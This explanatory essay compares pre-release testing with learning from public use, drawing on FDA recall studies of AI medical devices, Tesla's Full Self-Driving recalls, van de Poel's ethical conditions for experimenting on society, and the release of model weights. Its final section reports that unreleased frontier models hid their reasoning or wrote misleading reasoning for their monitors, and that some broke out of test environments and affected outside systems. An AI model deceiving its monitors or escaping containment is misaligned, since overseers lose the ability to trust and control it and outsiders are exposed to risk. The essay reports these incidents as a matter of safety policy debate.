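Morone and Woodhouse agree with Wildavsky that people can't plan everything in advance. They had expected to find that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly, but across five cases, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals, they found the elements of a sensible system. Regulators tried to limit the damage from possible mistakes, erred on the side of caution, and had dangers tested where they could instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. The technologies they studied had not yet produced a catastrophe, so luck may explain some of the record, as they concede.

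With AI, the clearest irreversible step is publishing a model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes a developer who has done so can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Amodei's company competes with open models, but his technical point is correct regardless. Supporters of open models regard the developer's loss of control as the models' main strength, because no single company can decide who uses them.

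### Medical devices with no reported clinical test

Medicine offers some statistical evidence on what happens when products reach the public with little testing on people. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall records in November 2024.

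Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of these, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Even so, 96.6% of all the devices had no recall in their first year. The most common cause of recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of the others would. The calculation adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but a company that skips clinical tests may also be careless in other ways, and some companies may have run tests without reporting them. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest could reflect investors'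 pressure to launch quickly. Larger companies might also have more units in use, which would give people more chances to notice a fault.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) later found a weaker link in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024, which let them account for how long each had been on the market. Forty-three were recalled. At any given time, the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices with no information about clinical studies as for those with published ones, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Together, the two studies make it likely that missing validation goes with more recalls, though the true effect could be much smaller than 2.8.

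Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. A patient whose scan wrongly came back clear may not learn of the mistake for years, and may never connect it with the software. A clinical trial can find such errors by comparing the device's answers with a reliable diagnosis, which is often unavailable in ordinary use.

### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Tesla has relied on its customers' driving more openly than any other large carmaker. In a 2016 plan, its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected regulators worldwide to want about six billion miles of evidence before approving self-driving cars. He argued that Tesla's driver assistance, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or lawsuits. From October 2020, Tesla let selected owners try a test version of its Full Self-Driving software and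 told them to stay ready to take over, because the car might "do the wrong thing at the worst time".

Tesla's recall filings with NHTSA contain good evidence for both sides. In October 2021, version 10.3 of its driving software made some cars give false collision warnings and brake for no reason. Owners noticed at once, and Tesla began undoing the update within a day of releasing it and sent out a repair the day after that. It traced the fault to a communication error in cars that had woken from a standby mode. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and Tesla reported no crashes in its filing. Musk said the company had a public test because its own testers could not try every hardware configuration in every condition. Few testers would have thought to try waking a car from standby, or to leave the hour's pause that triggered the Claude Code bug.

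In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to remove a feature that let them roll slowly through some all-way stops, where the law requires a full stop, if the software detected nobody nearby. Tesla had designed the feature deliberately, and it had been in use for more than a year. Many people drive that way themselves, and Tesla's drivers did not see the behavior as a problem to report, so more miles on the road would not have exposed it.

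Koopman has long criticised public-road testing that depends on untrained customers. Professional test drivers learn how the system fails, work limited shifts and are monitored for attention, while ordinary owners have none of these safeguards. Supervising the car also gets harder as the software improves, because drivers get bored. In a hypothetical case, if a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver catches 99.9% of them, one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes 100 times better but the bored driver catches only 90% of its mistakes, one still gets through every 100,000 miles.

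Supervision also works only if the driver has time to react. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights and crossed into oncoming lanes. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had received enough warning to intervene.

### Conditions for an experiment on the public

Van de Poel starts from the idea that releasing a new technology is always an experiment on society, because some effects appear only in use. He takes the ethical principles that govern medical research and derives sixteen conditions from them:

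| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containing risks as far as reasonably possible; deliberate, gradual scaling up; flexibility, without locking society into the technology; not undermining resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibility for running, adapting and stopping the experiment |
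| Respect for autonomy | Informing the people involved; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; a say for those people in how the experiment runs; the ability to withdraw |
| Justice | Protection for the vulnerable; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

Van de Poel's framework allows some trial and error. He thinks attempts to predict a technology's effects often fail, and he took the condition about resilience from Wildavsky. But his first condition rules out testing on the public in place of laboratory or field tests that a developer could reasonably have run.

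Tesla's programme meets some of these conditions. The company informed owners, monitored their driving and widened access gradually, and it could repair cars remotely. But cyclists on public roads couldn't opt out of the trial. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles, so no public body had to approve the trial in advance. Waymo needed permits from California and later lost access to the state's freeways, which gave the public at least an indirect say.

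Van de Poel intends the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and other moral reasons can override any of them. Much depends on how words such as "reasonable" are interpreted. RAND's estimate could be a reason to relax the first condition if running every possible test would keep a safer car off the road for ten years.

### Where the two sides disagree

OpenAI tests its models before release, and van de Poel accepts that some learning can happen only afterwards. The disagreement is mostly about four features of a particular release, and the same person could reasonably support one release and oppose another:

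| Release | Is the failure small and reversible? | Will anyone notice? | Who bears the risk? | Could an earlier test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's shorter prompt | The prompt is, a fire is not | Perhaps only after a fire | Customers and their households | Yes, a replay with a suitable grader |
| Tesla's version 10.3 | Quickly reversed, but sudden braking can cause a crash | Yes, within hours | Owners and the cars behind them | Yes, if testers had thought of the standby mode |
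| Tesla's rolling stops | Usually | Drivers had no reason to object | Other people at the junction | Yes, it was deliberate |
| A device that misses tumours | Not for the patient | Often years later | Patients | Yes, a clinical trial |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Only in part, since copies run out of the developer's sight | Anyone whom a user might harm | Only in part, since other people can alter the model |

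The best case for trial and error is version 10.3, where an unusual combination of conditions caused an obvious fault that Tesla could reverse. Even then, Tesla might have found the fault with a smaller and better-trained group of drivers. The case for trial and error is weak for the rolling stops and the medical devices, because a cheaper or safer test was available and real use was bad at revealing the problem.

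The hardest releases are those that could do severe harm that only real use would reveal. More offline testing may miss the danger, and learning from real use may cause too much harm. A developer can limit the scale of the release by starting with a few trusted users and limited powers, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies were discussing whether to keep releases at that stage instead of expanding them.

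### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Many employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with their help.

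This already happens to some extent. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of ordinary research.

When a company uses a model only internally, it knows every user, can record everything the model does, and can switch it off without disrupting a customer's business. Outsiders also can't misuse the model, because they have no access to it. But an agent's actions can still affect outsiders, as they did when models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. The owners of the outside systems were exposed to risk from tests they didn't know about. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added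 monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

If a company uses a model only internally, the model's users are mostly engineers and researchers, so the company would learn little about how it affects a lonely teenager or a patient looking for medical advice. Independent researchers can't examine the model unless the company invites them. And if the model writes code or training data for its successors, a subtle fault could pass into systems that the company does release, without any outsider having seen the original model.

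Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some of the employees still feared that executives would put profits first. Others inside and outside the companies wanted them to stop training new models, because a developer takes on some of the risk as soon as it trains a model and starts using it. Anthropic had taken a smaller step, delaying the start of one recent model's training to allow time for more security.
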